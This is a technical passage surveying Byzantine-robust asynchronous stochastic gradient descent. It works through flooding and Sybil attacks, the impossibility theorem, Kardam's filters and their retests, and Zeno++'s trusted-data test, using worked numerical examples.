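In the worked example, H is 1. The gradient computed at 8 becomes 8 + 1 × (1 − 8) = 1, and the gradients computed at 4 and 2 also become 1. If the attacker received the current model, the correction leaves its gradient of 8 unchanged. The server now has 1, 1, 1, 1 and 8, with a median of 1. The correction is exact because the curvature is constant. On losses whose curvature varies, it becomes less accurate as the current model moves further from the one the worker used.

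The difficulty is the size of the Hessian H, which has d² entries for a model with d parameters. As Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2016) point out in *Asynchronous Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delay Compensation*, a network with millions of parameters has a Hessian with trillions of entries. At four bytes each, a trillion entries take up four terabytes. The correction needs only the product of H with a given vector, and some methods compute just that, but Zheng and colleagues reject them because they would double each worker's computation and communication. With about the same extra work, a worker could compute a new gradient at the current model. Damaskinos and colleagues add that the server would have to wait for a group of gradients before each update, losing the main advantage of asynchronous training.

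### Cheaper corrections

Zheng and colleagues replace the Hessian with an estimate made from the gradient itself. They square each entry g of the late gradient and use

g + λ · g² · (current parameter − old parameter)

where λ is a tuning constant. The server needs only a copy of the model that it last sent to each worker. In tests on image recognition with honest workers, this made asynchronous SGD almost as accurate as training on a single machine. *Asynchronous Heavy-Tailed Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to clipped gradients and to workers that take several steps before reporting. Its argument for correcting late updates is that simply giving them less weight may throw away useful information.

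The squared gradient is a reasonable substitute for curvature only under certain conditions. Zheng and colleagues justify it for a standard classification loss, as the model approaches its best fit. It would fail badly in the worked example, where the squared gradient at 8 is 64 but the curvature is 1. The substitution also gives a Byzantine worker more influence, because doubling the gradient the worker sends would quadruple the correction.

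Gao and colleagues instead estimate the effect of curvature from how each worker's gradients changed as the model changed in recent updates. They use L-BFGS, a standard technique that never builds the full matrix. When they compared the estimates with the workers' actual updates on a clothing-image classification task, the average error was 81% of the update's length between updates 200 and 300. It then fell steadily, and was 59% from update 700 onwards. An error of 59% can turn a vector by as much as 36 degrees. Some of the error may be sampling noise, which would also separate two fresh gradients, but the estimates clearly cannot replace a set of simultaneous gradients. They are still useful because a robust aggregator can tolerate some spread.

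### When old gradients are close enough

Another option is to leave the old gradients uncorrected and keep the model from moving far. In the numerical example, steps a tenth as long would reduce the bound at 20 updates from 1.02 to 0.03, only one and a half times the value for simultaneous gradients. But the model would need more updates to cover the same distance, which could cancel the time that asynchrony saves.

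*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* provides evidence that vectors of different ages can be compared in practice. In each round, the server collects momentum from only a random sample of workers and uses stored vectors for the rest. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada argue that the stored vectors approximate fresh gradients well if steps are small and the delay is not too long. In an image-recognition test with a fifth of the workers Byzantine and only a tenth sampled per round, this method was the most accurate of those they compared, some of which failed altogether.

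The largest step that the proof allows when the server samples a tenth of the workers is at most a tenth of what it allows when the server samples all of them. The setting is also easier than asynchronous SGD, because the server decides who reports. At that sampling rate, a given worker has only about a 1% chance of going 44 rounds without being chosen. In asynchronous SGD, the workers' speeds determine the delays, and an attacker can lengthen an honest worker's delay, counted in updates, by reporting more often.

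The server never has several gradients of the current model unless it stops the workers and restarts them together. It may still have gradients similar enough to compare, but no fixed delay separates these from the rest. A gradient 20 updates old may be almost as good as a new one where the loss is nearly linear and the steps are short, while one that is three updates old can distort the median where the loss curves sharply.

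## What happens when one worker reports far more often than the others?

In asynchronous SGD, workers that report more often have more influence over the model. In the three-worker example, A sends 62% of the gradients simply because it has the fastest machine. If A were Byzantine, it would control most of the training steps without having to report more often than usual.

A Byzantine worker can report much more often than an honest one by flooding, because it can send any vector without first computing a gradient. Otsuka and colleagues tested two such floods. In one, every message contains the same arbitrary vector, and in the other, each message contains a new random one. An attacker can send these messages about as fast as its connection allows.

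### From a minority of workers to a majority of updates

Otsuka and colleagues model flooding with workers that report at random moments, each at its own average rate. Five of the workers are Byzantine (the paper's main text gives 25 workers in all, its appendix 20). At normal speed, these five together send one update for every two from the honest workers, or a third of the total. If they speed up by a factor r, they send r updates for every two honest ones, so their share of updates is

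r / (2 + r)

The table shows what this means for 15 honest workers. The last two columns follow from the model.

| Speed-up r | Byzantine share of updates | Average delay of an honest gradient | Chance that most of 11 successive updates are Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 22.5 updates | 12% |
| 3 | 60% | 37.5 updates | 75% |
| 10 | 83% | 90 updates | 99.5% |
| 30 | 94% | 240 updates | over 99.99% |

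The attackers only need to double their speed to send half of all updates. At r = 30, the server processes about 260,000 updates to receive 16,000 honest ones.

Flooding also makes honest gradients staler, because each Byzantine update adds one to the delay of every honest gradient in progress. A worker that reports again at once has a delay of only 1. At r = 30, the average delay is 240 updates for an honest gradient and about 5 for a Byzantine one. The usual remedies for staleness therefore favour the attacker. If the server made each step inversely proportional to the gradient's delay, a typical honest gradient would get a step about one forty-fifth as long as a typical Byzantine one. If it discarded gradients more than 100 updates old, it would lose most of the honest ones.

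Take the loss x²/2 again, which is lowest at x = 0. Honest workers send the gradient x, and Byzantine workers always send −1. If we ignore delay, the model settles around x = r/2, where two honest gradients cancel r Byzantine ones. This is 0.5 when r = 1 and 15 when r = 30.

Clipping does not solve this, because it limits the damage from one huge gradient but not from many moderate ones. Suppose the server shortens every gradient longer than 1 to length 1. The Byzantine gradients already have length 1, so they pass unchanged, and the honest gradients that oppose them can be no longer than 1. Once the attackers send more than half of the updates, the model drifts away from the minimum for as long as training lasts.

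The standard convergence proof doesn't help either. It shows that the real model stays close to an imaginary one without delays, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that under flooding the imaginary model may itself be built almost entirely from Byzantine updates.

### Comparing successive arrivals

One Byzantine worker may have sent all of the last 11 gradients the server received. Xie and colleagues therefore call it meaningless to take the median of those gradients as if they came from 11 workers.

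The last column of the table gives the odds when updates arrive at random. An attacker can do better by choosing when to send its updates. With a third of all updates, it could send 11 in a row and then stay silent for the next 22, filling one in every three groups of 11. Longer groups include older gradients, but they make a Byzantine majority less likely if the attacker's share is below half. If its share is above half, they make a Byzantine majority more likely.

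Keeping only the latest gradient from each worker gives every worker one vote in the median again, but a worker that reports more often still triggers more steps. Suppose x = 1, two honest workers have each sent a gradient of 1, and a third worker is Byzantine. The median is 1 whatever the third worker sends. With a step size of 0.1, however, each of its messages makes the server reuse the stored honest gradients and take another step of −0.1. After ten messages the model has reached the minimum, and after 30 it is at −2, where the loss is four times what it was at the start.

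### Should a defence count workers or updates?

Most papers limit the fraction of workers that are Byzantine. Dahan and Levy instead limit the fraction of updates that come from Byzantine workers, which they consider a more natural measure.

They assume that after any number of updates t, at most λt have come from Byzantine workers, where λ is a constant below one half. This is looser than the usual limit in one respect, since 15 of 25 workers could be Byzantine if they were slow enough to send only 40% of the updates. But the assumption must hold throughout training, which makes it stricter than a limit on the final total. For example, neither of the first two updates can come from a Byzantine worker.

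Later in training, the assumption permits long bursts of Byzantine updates. If λ is one third and the first 1,000 updates are honest, the next 500 could all be Byzantine. Dahan and Levy limit such bursts with a second assumption, that no worker's delay exceeds a fixed multiple of that worker's shortest delay.

Otsuka and colleagues reply that assumptions of this kind avoid the main difficulty, which is that a Byzantine worker can make other workers' delays as long as it likes by flooding. The objection is fair if the threat is an attacker, since nothing in asynchronous SGD keeps the Byzantine share of reports below one half. It is weaker for accidental faults, because a machine with faulty memory or mislabelled data will probably report at its usual rate, although even that rate may be too high if the machine is as fast as A.

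The tests in Dahan and Levy's code reflect their assumption by making every third update Byzantine. They therefore measure how well a method handles a fixed share of harmful gradients, not whether it can keep that share down.

### The impossibility theorem

Damaskinos and colleagues prove that some restriction is unavoidable. They call a method Byzantine-resilient if the gradient at the current model converges to zero with probability 1, whatever the Byzantine workers do, for every loss function that meets certain conditions, such as smoothness. No distributed SGD method is Byzantine-resilient, even against a single Byzantine worker, if there is no limit on delay and no limit on how many successive gradients the method accepts from one worker.

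The proof is short:

1. Because delays have no limit, a Byzantine worker can be faster than the honest workers by any margin. Any number of its gradients can therefore arrive before the next honest one.
2. Because the method has no limit on successive gradients from one worker, the server may accept all of them.
3. The Byzantine worker can then steer the model in arbitrarily bad directions, and training never converges.

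In the published proof, no honest gradient gets through, but the attack can work even when every honest gradient eventually arrives. Suppose the server restricts each gradient so tightly that a Byzantine one can undo only a thousandth of an honest step. The attacker can still stop training from making progress by sending a thousand Byzantine gradients between one honest gradient and the next.

Limiting each worker separately is not enough to prevent this, because two Byzantine workers could supply every update by taking turns, without either sending two gradients in a row. The frequency filter in Kardam, the defence that Damaskinos and colleagues built around the theorem, therefore limits how many recent updates any group of f workers can have sent.

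### The argument from consensus

Damaskinos and colleagues also sketch a second proof, based on an earlier result in distributed computing. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson considered a group of computers that each start with a 0 or a 1 and must all settle on the same value. The network eventually delivers every message, but with no limit on the delay, and one computer may stop without warning. The others cannot tell whether it has stopped or is just slow. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure can then guarantee that the computers ever reach a decision.

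The proof has two parts. First, at least one combination of starting values must leave the outcome open. Otherwise, if we changed the computers' values one at a time to get from a combination that leads to 0 to one that leads to 1, changing a single computer's value would at some point reverse the outcome. But if that computer had stopped at the start, the others could not know its value, so they would decide the same way in both cases.

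Second, whenever the outcome is open, the network can time the delivery of the longest-waiting message so that the outcome stays open. If the network repeats this forever, it delivers every message, but the computers never reach a decision.

Damaskinos and colleagues argue that no asynchronous SGD method can resist Byzantine workers without restricting successive gradients, because such a method could be used to reach consensus, which is impossible. They give this argument in one sentence and don't show how the method would be used to reach consensus.

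It is much weaker than the first proof. One problem is that the consensus theorem allows any computer to fail, whereas Kardam relies on a server that never fails. If one computer is reliable and fewer than a third of the others are Byzantine, consensus is easy, because the reliable computer can wait for n − f values and announce the majority. Damaskinos and colleagues suggest making the server reliable by replicating it, but keeping the replicas in agreement is itself a consensus problem.

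SGD also requires less than consensus does. It uses random samples and approaches its answer gradually, while the theorem applies to deterministic computers that must reach an exact decision. Fischer and colleagues mention that requiring a decision only with probability 1 might avoid their result.

*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020), a later paper that shares two authors with Kardam, undermines the link more directly. It proves that learning needs only what it calls averaging agreement, rather than consensus. In averaging agreement, the honest machines' vectors end up close to one another and not too far from their original average. The machines can halve the largest distance between their vectors as often as they like, and ten halvings bring it below a thousandth of its original size. This is possible on an asynchronous network with n ≥ 3f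 + 1 machines, even without a trusted server.

The result does not refute the impossibility theorem, which relies only on the flooding argument. The machines work in numbered rounds, and each waits for a quorum of messages from the current round, so a machine gains nothing by sending more than one message per round.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Although the theorem is stated for any distributed SGD method, the third step of its proof assumes that the server can't recognise a bad gradient. This is reasonable in Damaskinos and colleagues' set-up, because the server sees only the gradient and the number of the model that the worker used. But a server with all the training data could calculate the loss before and after each proposed step and refuse any step that raised it. It could then safely accept any number of gradients in a row from one worker.

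The proof therefore depends on four premises, and a defence can escape the theorem by making any one of them false.

- One worker can supply any number of successive updates. The server can refuse gradients from workers that have sent too many recently, as Kardam's frequency filter does. Such a limit also holds back honest workers with fast machines.
- Delays have no limit. If each of 20 honest workers always reports within τ updates, honest updates are certain to be in the majority only if τ is below 40. When 25 workers report equally often, each already has a delay of 25, so this leaves little room for the slow workers that make asynchronous SGD attractive in the first place. The server can enforce a limit by pausing until late workers report, but it can't wait for all of them, because a Byzantine worker may never answer.
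- The server has no outside information. Zeno++ uses a small trusted dataset to check whether a gradient is likely to reduce the loss. Xie and colleagues prove that it converges with no limit on the workers' delays or on how many of them are Byzantine.
- Every accepted update counts in full. The server can instead give a worker's repeated updates less and less weight, which is the idea behind Throttle, the method that Otsuka and colleagues propose. The weights have to fall fast enough. Weights of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on add up to more than any fixed number if the worker sends enough updates, whereas 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on never add up to more than 2.

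### Faked identities

To limit what any one worker can do, the server must be able to identify which worker sent each gradient. An attacker can get around the limit by sending gradients in other workers' names or by registering many workers of its own.

Xie and colleagues object to Kardam on the first ground. Honest workers report repeatedly in asynchronous training, so the server can't detect impersonation by looking for duplicate names. An attacker who impersonates an honest worker can also use up that worker's allowance under a rate limit, so the server rejects the worker's real gradients when they arrive.

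Digital signatures prevent impersonation if the server knows each worker's key, but they don't stop one attacker from creating a thousand keys and registering each as a separate worker. This is called a Sybil attack, a name introduced in Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*.

In plain asynchronous SGD, a Sybil attack and a flood have the same effect, because the server applies every gradient in full regardless of who sent it. One worker that reports ten times as often as the others has as much influence as ten workers. The difference matters once the server limits each worker. If every worker could send only one update per round, an attacker facing 15 honest workers would need 225 identities to match the 94% share in the table.

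When workers hold different data, an attacker with two false names can be enough to corrupt the model. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a synchronous classifier of handwritten digits on ten honest workers, each with the images of one digit. The attacker's workers held images of 1s labelled as 7s. With one such worker, the finished model classified 36% of 1s as 7s, and with two, 96%. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%, so the attack would be easy to miss. The attacker controlled only two of the 12 workers, but those two outnumbered the one honest worker that had any 1s.

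Fung and colleagues respond with FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to workers whose updates keep pointing in similar directions. It assumes that false workers share a goal and that honest ones have varied data. FoolsGold needs no estimate of the number of attackers, but it assumes synchronous rounds, and a flood of random vectors would have no shared direction for it to detect.

Douceur considers whether a system could detect false identities without a trusted authority. The natural approach is to give each participant a task that uses up most of its resources, such as a puzzle that is slow to solve but quick to check. He proves that a participant with ten times the resources of the weakest one can still pass as ten participants. He also proves that unless all participants do the task at the same time, one of them can pass as any number of participants by solving puzzles under one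 name after another on the same computer.

Both limits are a problem for asynchronous SGD, which is meant to let machines of unequal speed work without waiting for one another. In the three-worker example, A is four and a half times as fast as C, so a test that C could pass would let A pass as four workers. Testing all workers at once would also require a simultaneous round, which asynchronous training avoids.

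Douceur concludes that large systems need a trusted authority to certify identities. This is straightforward in a data centre, where the operator installed the machines, but much harder in federated learning on the public's phones. Fung and colleagues assume that an attacker can get past account checks by creating accounts or taking over honest ones. Of the defences that the impossibility theorem does not rule out, only those that use outside information can work without identities, because they test each gradient regardless of who sent it. Zeno++, for example, accepts gradients from anonymous workers.

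## Can a gradient be judged by how fast gradients have been changing?

Kardam, which Damaskinos and colleagues published in 2018, was the first defence designed for asynchronous SGD. It relies on smoothness, meaning that a small change in the model should produce only a small change in the gradient. It therefore treats a large change in the gradient after a small change in the model as suspect. Kardam also limits how often each worker can contribute and gives stale gradients less weight.

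### The Lipschitz filter

Each worker divides the change between its last two gradients by the distance between the two models it computed them on:

worker's ratio = ‖g − g_previous‖ / ‖x − x_previous‖

This is a rough estimate of the curvature of the loss, and its upper limit, without noise, is the smoothness constant L (also called the Lipschitz constant, hence the filter's name). When a gradient g arrives, the server computes a similar ratio, using the last gradient it accepted and the model's last step:

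incoming ratio = ‖g − g_accepted‖ / ‖x(t) − x(t−1)‖

The server accepts g if the incoming ratio is no larger than the (n − f)/n quantile of the workers' ratios. With ten workers and f = 3, that threshold is the seventh smallest of the ten ratios.

The filter therefore still compares workers, but by one ratio each instead of by whole gradients, so a gradient's age matters less. With the loss x²/2, honest gradients computed at x = 1 and x = 8 are very different, but every honest worker's ratio is 1. The filter also needs little computation, since the server only measures two distances and ranks n numbers. A Byzantine worker can report any ratio, but if three of ten workers are Byzantine, the threshold always lies between the fourth smallest and the largest honest ratio.

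In the earlier example, the model moves from 8 to 4, 2 and 1 with a step size of 0.5. The last step went from 2 to 1, and the last accepted gradient was 2. The threshold is 1.

| Incoming gradient | Incoming ratio | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest, computed at the current model) | 1 | Yes |
| 4 (honest, two updates old) | 2 | No |
| 8 (honest, three updates old) | 6 | No |
| −10 (reversed and ten times too long) | 12 | No |
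| 3 (Byzantine) | 1 | Yes |

The filter catches the crude attack, but it also rejects both late gradients. A late gradient comes from an old model, so the numerator of the incoming ratio spans several updates, while the denominator covers only the last one. Damaskinos and colleagues accept that the filter will reject some honest workers. They expect it to reject fast workers that reach a sharply curved region before the others, and slow workers that are still in one after the others have left.

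Noise causes a similar mismatch. Suppose again that σ = 0.1, L = 1 and each step has length 0.05. If ten workers take turns, a worker's successive models are ten updates, or up to 0.5, apart. At that distance, its two gradients differ by about 0.52, a ratio of about 1. The server divides by a single step of 0.05, but two successive honest gradients differ by about 0.15, mostly because of noise, so their ratio is about 3. By this estimate, a typical honest gradient would fail even if it were perfectly fresh. Damaskinos and colleagues saw far fewer rejections in their tests, so either noise mattered less there or their code computed the ratios differently from the published definition.

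### The frequency filter

A Byzantine worker that passes the Lipschitz filter once can make its next gradient pass more easily. In the example, the Byzantine gradient of 3 moves the model from 1 to −0.5. Because that step has length 1.5, the server will now accept anything within 1.5 of the last accepted gradient, the attacker's 3. The attacker can send 4.5, then 6.75, and so on, driving the model away from the minimum faster and faster. An honest worker that computes its gradient at −0.5 sends −0.5, which the server rejects because its ratio is 2.3.

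*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) describes a related weakness in a Lipschitz filter. Workers in its algorithm, LiuBei, use the filter to check models from servers that may be Byzantine. A Byzantine server can craft a model that passes this filter but is arbitrarily far from the correct ones, so LiuBei adds a second filter that limits the distance between successive models.

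Kardam's second filter limits how often any group of f workers can contribute. The server keeps a list of the workers that sent the last 2f accepted gradients. When a new gradient passes the Lipschitz filter, the server adds its sender to the list, which then has 2f + 1 entries. If any f workers account for more than f of those entries, the server rejects the gradient.

Any f workers together supply at most f of any 2f + 1 successive accepted gradients. There are at most f Byzantine workers, so at least f + 1 of those gradients come from honest workers, however fast the Byzantine workers send. This kind of restriction is needed because of the impossibility theorem.

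The rule in effect requires all 2f + 1 entries on the list to belong to different workers. If one worker appeared twice, that worker and any f − 1 others on the list would account for at least f + 1 entries, which the rule forbids. With f = 3, once the server has accepted a worker's gradient, it cannot accept another from that worker until it has accepted gradients from six others.

This gives up much of the speed of asynchronous training. With f = 1 in the three-worker example, the server would have to accept gradients from A, B and C in strict rotation. It could accept about 30 gradients in 90 seconds instead of 73, no more than a synchronous server would use. (Three workers are too few for Kardam's guarantee, which needs n > 3f + 1.) With more workers, the rotation can be less strict, but attackers can prevent this by staying silent. If three of ten workers never report, the other seven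 must take turns and can go no faster than the slowest of them allows. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the filter may be too harsh and can lead to a shuffled round-robin schedule.

Together, the two filters can also stop training. After the Byzantine gradient of 3 in the example, the frequency filter bars the attacker from sending another, but the Lipschitz filter rejects every fresh honest gradient. The model then stays at −0.5 unless the threshold changes or a suitably old gradient arrives. Damaskinos and colleagues argue that Kardam can't stall because at least 2f + 1 honest workers remain to update the model, but this assumes that the Lipschitz filter accepts those workers' gradients.

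### Giving stale gradients less weight

Kardam multiplies each accepted gradient by a weight that is 1 when the gradient's delay τ is 0 and falls as τ grows. Damaskinos and colleagues compared the weight 1/(1 + τ), from an earlier method called DynSGD, with two exponential weights, e^(−0.2τ) and e^(−0.5τ).

They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with honest workers and simulated delays averaging 12 updates. At a delay of 12, the weight is 0.077 under 1/(1 + τ), 0.091 under the gentler exponential and 0.002 under the steeper one. Without weighting, asynchronous SGD diverged. The gentler exponential trained fastest, while the steeper one was slower because it gave many gradients almost no weight. With much longer delays, 1/(1 + τ) did better than the gentler exponential, whose weights had also become tiny. The best choice therefore depends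 on the expected delays.

The weighting is useful, but it has little effect in the convergence theorem. The theorem makes the step size inversely proportional to the total weight of the gradients in each update. If the server applies one gradient at a time, as in asynchronous SGD, a larger step size exactly cancels a smaller weight.

### How many useful gradients get through

Damaskinos and colleagues prove that the useful share of gradients after the Lipschitz filter lies between

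(n − 2f)/(n − f) and (n − f)/n

For n = 10 and f = 3, between 57% and 70% of honest workers' gradients pass. The share is 70% when every worker is honest, because the threshold is the seventh smallest of ten ratios, so seven of the ten gradients pass. It falls to 57% when the three Byzantine workers send harmless-looking gradients with tiny ratios. These take three of the seven passing places and leave four for the seven honest workers.

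The two percentages have different denominators, since seven out of ten is a share of all gradients and four out of seven is a share of the honest ones. If all ten workers report equally often, the four useful workers supply 40% of what the server receives. The bound also doesn't count the gradients that the frequency filter rejects, and its proof treats the incoming ratio as one of the ten in the ranking. Under the published definition, the incoming ratio is separate from those ten, and delay and noise can make it larger than all of them.

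In tests on CIFAR-100 with ten honest workers and f = 3, Kardam dropped 27.9% of gradients with the weight 1/(1 + τ) and 19.6% with the gentler exponential weight. Both are within the 30% that the bound allows when nobody attacks. Dropping these gradients did not increase the number of accepted updates that training needed.

In the one attack tested, three of the ten workers reversed their gradients and made them ten times longer. Kardam caught every Byzantine gradient. This result means little without the share of honest gradients Kardam rejected in the same test, because a filter that rejected every gradient would also catch all the Byzantine ones.

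### The first retest

Xie and colleagues measured both shares when they compared Kardam with their own method, Zeno++. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, setting aside 2,500 as the server's trusted dataset and dividing the rest at random among ten workers. The model had four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. They simulated asynchrony by delaying each gradient by a random number of updates, up to a maximum of 5 or 15 in the main attack tests. They repeated each experiment ten times. Every algorithm received the same number of gradients per pass through the data, so a method that rejected more gradients trained on fewer.

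With no attack and f set to 2, Kardam trained more slowly than plain asynchronous SGD, especially with longer delays. In the attack tests, four or eight of the ten workers sent gradients that were reversed and multiplied by ten, the same attack Damaskinos and colleagues had used. Kardam again caught all the Byzantine gradients, but it also rejected nearly 99% of the honest ones. With four attackers and long delays it made no progress, and with eight it failed altogether. It did worse than training on the server's 2,500 photographs alone.

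Xie and colleagues suggest that one reason is that Kardam assumes at least f + 1 of any 2f + 1 successive gradients the server receives are honest. They say Byzantine workers can easily break this assumption by sending long bursts of gradients.

This explanation doesn't distinguish received gradients from accepted ones. Kardam's lemma concerns only accepted gradients, and the frequency filter enforces the condition whatever order the gradients arrive in. A burst of rejected gradients does not enter the filter's list, replace the last accepted gradient or change the model. Nor does it make honest gradients staler, since delay is measured in model updates. The burst alone therefore gives the server no reason to reject the honest gradients that follow.

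A likelier cause is that the tests had too many Byzantine workers. Kardam's guarantee needs n to be greater than 3f + 1, so with ten workers it covers at most two attackers, and the tests had four or eight. If Xie and colleagues set f to the true number, the frequency filter alone could account for most of the rejections. With f = 4, any nine successive accepted gradients must come from nine different workers. Only six workers are honest, so if the same four attack throughout and the server rejects everything they send, it can accept only six gradients in total. With f = 8, the filter requires 17 different workers, but there are only ten.

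The threat model of Xie and colleagues also allows different workers to be Byzantine at different times. All ten workers might then sometimes get a gradient accepted, but with f = 4 the filter would still block eight of them at any moment. Changing which workers are Byzantine also undermines the lemma, which assumes that the same f workers are Byzantine throughout the window.

So the 99% figure shows only that Kardam fails badly outside its limits, not how it performs within them. That failure still matters in practice because no one can be sure how many workers are Byzantine.

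### A retest within Kardam's limits

*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* reports a fairer trial. The trial also used CIFAR-10 and the reversed, tenfold gradients, but only three of the 30 workers were Byzantine, and they sent 10% of all gradients. If the gradients arrived in random order, at least four of any seven successive gradients would come from honest workers about 99.7% of the time, so even the condition that Xie and colleagues describe would nearly always hold. Kardam needs an estimate, f, of the number of attackers, so the experimenters tried several values. The table gives the share of gradients that each filter rejected.

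| Value of f | Honest, by frequency filter | Honest, by Lipschitz filter | Honest, total | Byzantine, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 41% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| 8 | 28% | 28% | 56.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 | 85% | 4% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

Kardam rejected honest and Byzantine gradients at almost exactly the same rate, so its filters did no better than discarding gradients at random. Training did not converge with any tested value of f. The first two values satisfy n > 3f + 1, so the failure cannot be due to too many attackers.

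The frequency filter's figures fit the rule that successive senders must all be different. With f = 14, any 29 successive accepted gradients must come from 29 of the 30 workers, so the order in which workers' gradients are accepted is nearly fixed. The Lipschitz filter's figures are harder to explain. Noise and delay may have hidden the difference between honest and reversed gradients. The reversed gradients that got through may also have become the standard for judging later ones, as in the one-parameter example.

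This result also conflicts with the two earlier tests, in which Kardam caught every reversed gradient. The tests used different networks, delays and numbers of workers, and perhaps each group also coded the ratios differently. In all three tests, Kardam could train a model when no one attacked. In the 30-worker test without attackers, it was only slightly less accurate than plain asynchronous SGD, though it took about 30% longer to process the same data. It could also train a model under a milder fault, when Byzantine workers added random noise to their gradients, but with a significant loss of accuracy. On a language-modelling task, the reversed gradients made training diverge.

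### What the convergence bound leaves unproved

Damaskinos and colleagues describe their own attack test as mostly illustrative. No one can test every possible attack, they argue, so a defence has to rest on mathematical proof. Their main convergence theorem limits the average squared gradient over T updates. Some of its terms shrink as T grows, but three do not. Written with σ² as the variance of a whole gradient, as before, they are

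σ² + 2σLD + L²D² = (σ + LD)²

The model eventually stays within distance D of the origin. Byzantine errors do not necessarily average out the way honest workers' noise does, so the proof keeps terms that would otherwise vanish.

The constant is too large to show that training makes progress. The proof takes the true gradient inside the region to be no longer than LD, so its squared length is at most L²D², which is already below (σ + LD)². Any model that stays inside the region therefore satisfies the limit, whether or not it improves. For the loss x²/2 with D = 8 and σ = 0.1, the limit is 65.6, and a model that never moved from x = 8, at the edge of the region, would satisfy it with a squared gradient of 64.

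Confinement is still useful because it prevents attackers from driving the model's parameters to infinity. It depends on the assumption that, far from the origin, the loss always slopes down towards the origin.

Another of their theorems, if it holds, would say more. It states that once training has settled, the average accepted gradient lies within an angle α of the true one, where

sin α ≈ σ / (length of the true gradient)

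As with the synchronous rules, the direction is reliable only while the true gradient is larger than the noise, so Kardam could make progress until the gradient shrank to about the size of the noise. This theorem also requires n > 3f + 1, but the tests of Kardam used n = 10 and f = 3, which makes n equal to 3f + 1 and so narrowly fails the condition.

The proof has a gap, however. It requires each accepted gradient to differ from the previous one by at most L times the model's last step, so that the permitted difference vanishes as the steps shrink. But the actual threshold is a quantile of the workers' ratios, not L, and those ratios contain noise. Smaller steps make the ratios larger, because a worker divides the same noise by a shorter distance. The permitted difference, which is the threshold multiplied by the last step, may therefore never fall to zero, and a Byzantine worker can then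 keep exploiting it in every accepted gradient it sends.

Damaskinos and colleagues' bounds therefore do not show that Kardam meets their own definition of Byzantine resilience, which requires the gradient to converge to zero.

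## Can the server judge each gradient against data of its own?

A server that holds some clean data, called a trusted dataset, can test each gradient as it arrives instead of comparing it with other workers' gradients. Zeno, a synchronous method published in 2018, used such data to estimate how much each worker's gradient would lower the loss. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* lists Zeno among the methods that filter out suspicious gradients and average the rest.

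Zeno ranks the gradients of a round against one another, which is impossible when they arrive singly. Xie and colleagues, who also wrote Zeno, therefore replaced the ranking with a fixed threshold. In Zeno+, their first asynchronous version, a gradient g receives the score

f_s(x) − f_s(x − ηg) − ρ‖g‖²

where f_s is the loss on a random sample of the trusted data. The first two terms give the drop in that loss if the server takes the step. The last is a penalty for long gradients, and its weight ρ has nothing to do with the spread ρ² of earlier sections. Computing the loss at a new model for every incoming gradient is expensive, so much so that Xie and colleagues left Zeno+ out of their own tests. Zeno++ is the cheaper version.

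### How Zeno++ tests a gradient

Zeno++ estimates the drop in the loss from its slope. If v is the gradient on the trusted data, a short step −ηg lowers the trusted loss by about η⟨v, g⟩. The inner product ⟨v, g⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and it equals ‖v‖ · ‖g‖ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The server works as follows:

1. It computes v on a random sample of the trusted data (128 images in the tests).
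2. When a gradient arrives, it rescales the gradient to the length of v. Call the result g.
3. It accepts g if η⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −ηε, where ε is a tolerance.
4. If g passes, it takes the step −ηg. Otherwise it leaves the model alone and waits for the next gradient.
5. It recomputes v in the background, for example after every k updates.

With k = 10, as in the tests, the server processes 12.8 trusted images per update on average, a tenth of what a worker processes for one gradient.

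Because g and v have the same length, only the angle between them matters. Dividing the test by η‖v‖² gives

cos θ ≥ ρ/η − ε/‖v‖²

Xie and colleagues used η = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1, which makes the right-hand side 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖².

| Length of v | Smallest cosine accepted | Largest angle accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019 | 89° |
| 2.24 | 0 | 90° |
| 1 | −0.08 | 95° |
| 0.5 | −0.38 | 112° |
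| 0.31 or less | −1 | 180° |

The filter gets looser as v gets shorter. Once ‖v‖² falls below about 0.098, it accepts gradients in every direction, even directly opposite to v. Then only the rescaling limits the harm, by keeping each step no longer than 0.031.

In the earlier example with the loss x²/2, the model is at 1 and honest gradients of 1, 2, 4 and 8 come from models of different ages. If v is 1, rescaling turns all four into 1 and they all pass, whereas Kardam rejected the 4 and the 8. An attacker's 8 also becomes 1 and does no harm, and an attacker's −10 becomes −1 and is rejected. But with many parameters, a late gradient can differ from v in direction as well as length, and rescaling does not correct the direction.

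The impossibility theorem does not apply to Zeno++, because the theorem's proof assumes that the server has no outside information. Zeno++ also does not need an honest majority, because it does not compare workers' gradients with one another. If eight of ten workers send reversed gradients and v is long enough, the server discards all of those gradients and trains on the other two workers' gradients.

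### What still gets past the test

The tolerance ε lets some harmful updates through near the end of training. Suppose that eight of every ten updates in the x²/2 example are reversed, and that v is always up to date. While x is above 0.31, the server rejects the reversed updates and the honest ones bring the model closer to 0. Below 0.31 the reversed updates pass, and each multiplies x by 1.1, while an honest one multiplies it by 0.9. Because reversed updates outnumber honest ones four to one, they push x back up, and the model hovers around 0.31 instead of settling at the minimum.

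Setting ε to zero would close this gap, but Zeno++ would still miss any rise in the loss that comes from curvature, because it uses only the slope. Zeno+ would have measured that rise. The penalty makes up for this only if ρ is at least Lη²/2. For L = 1 and η = 0.1, that minimum is 0.005, more than the 0.002 used in the tests.

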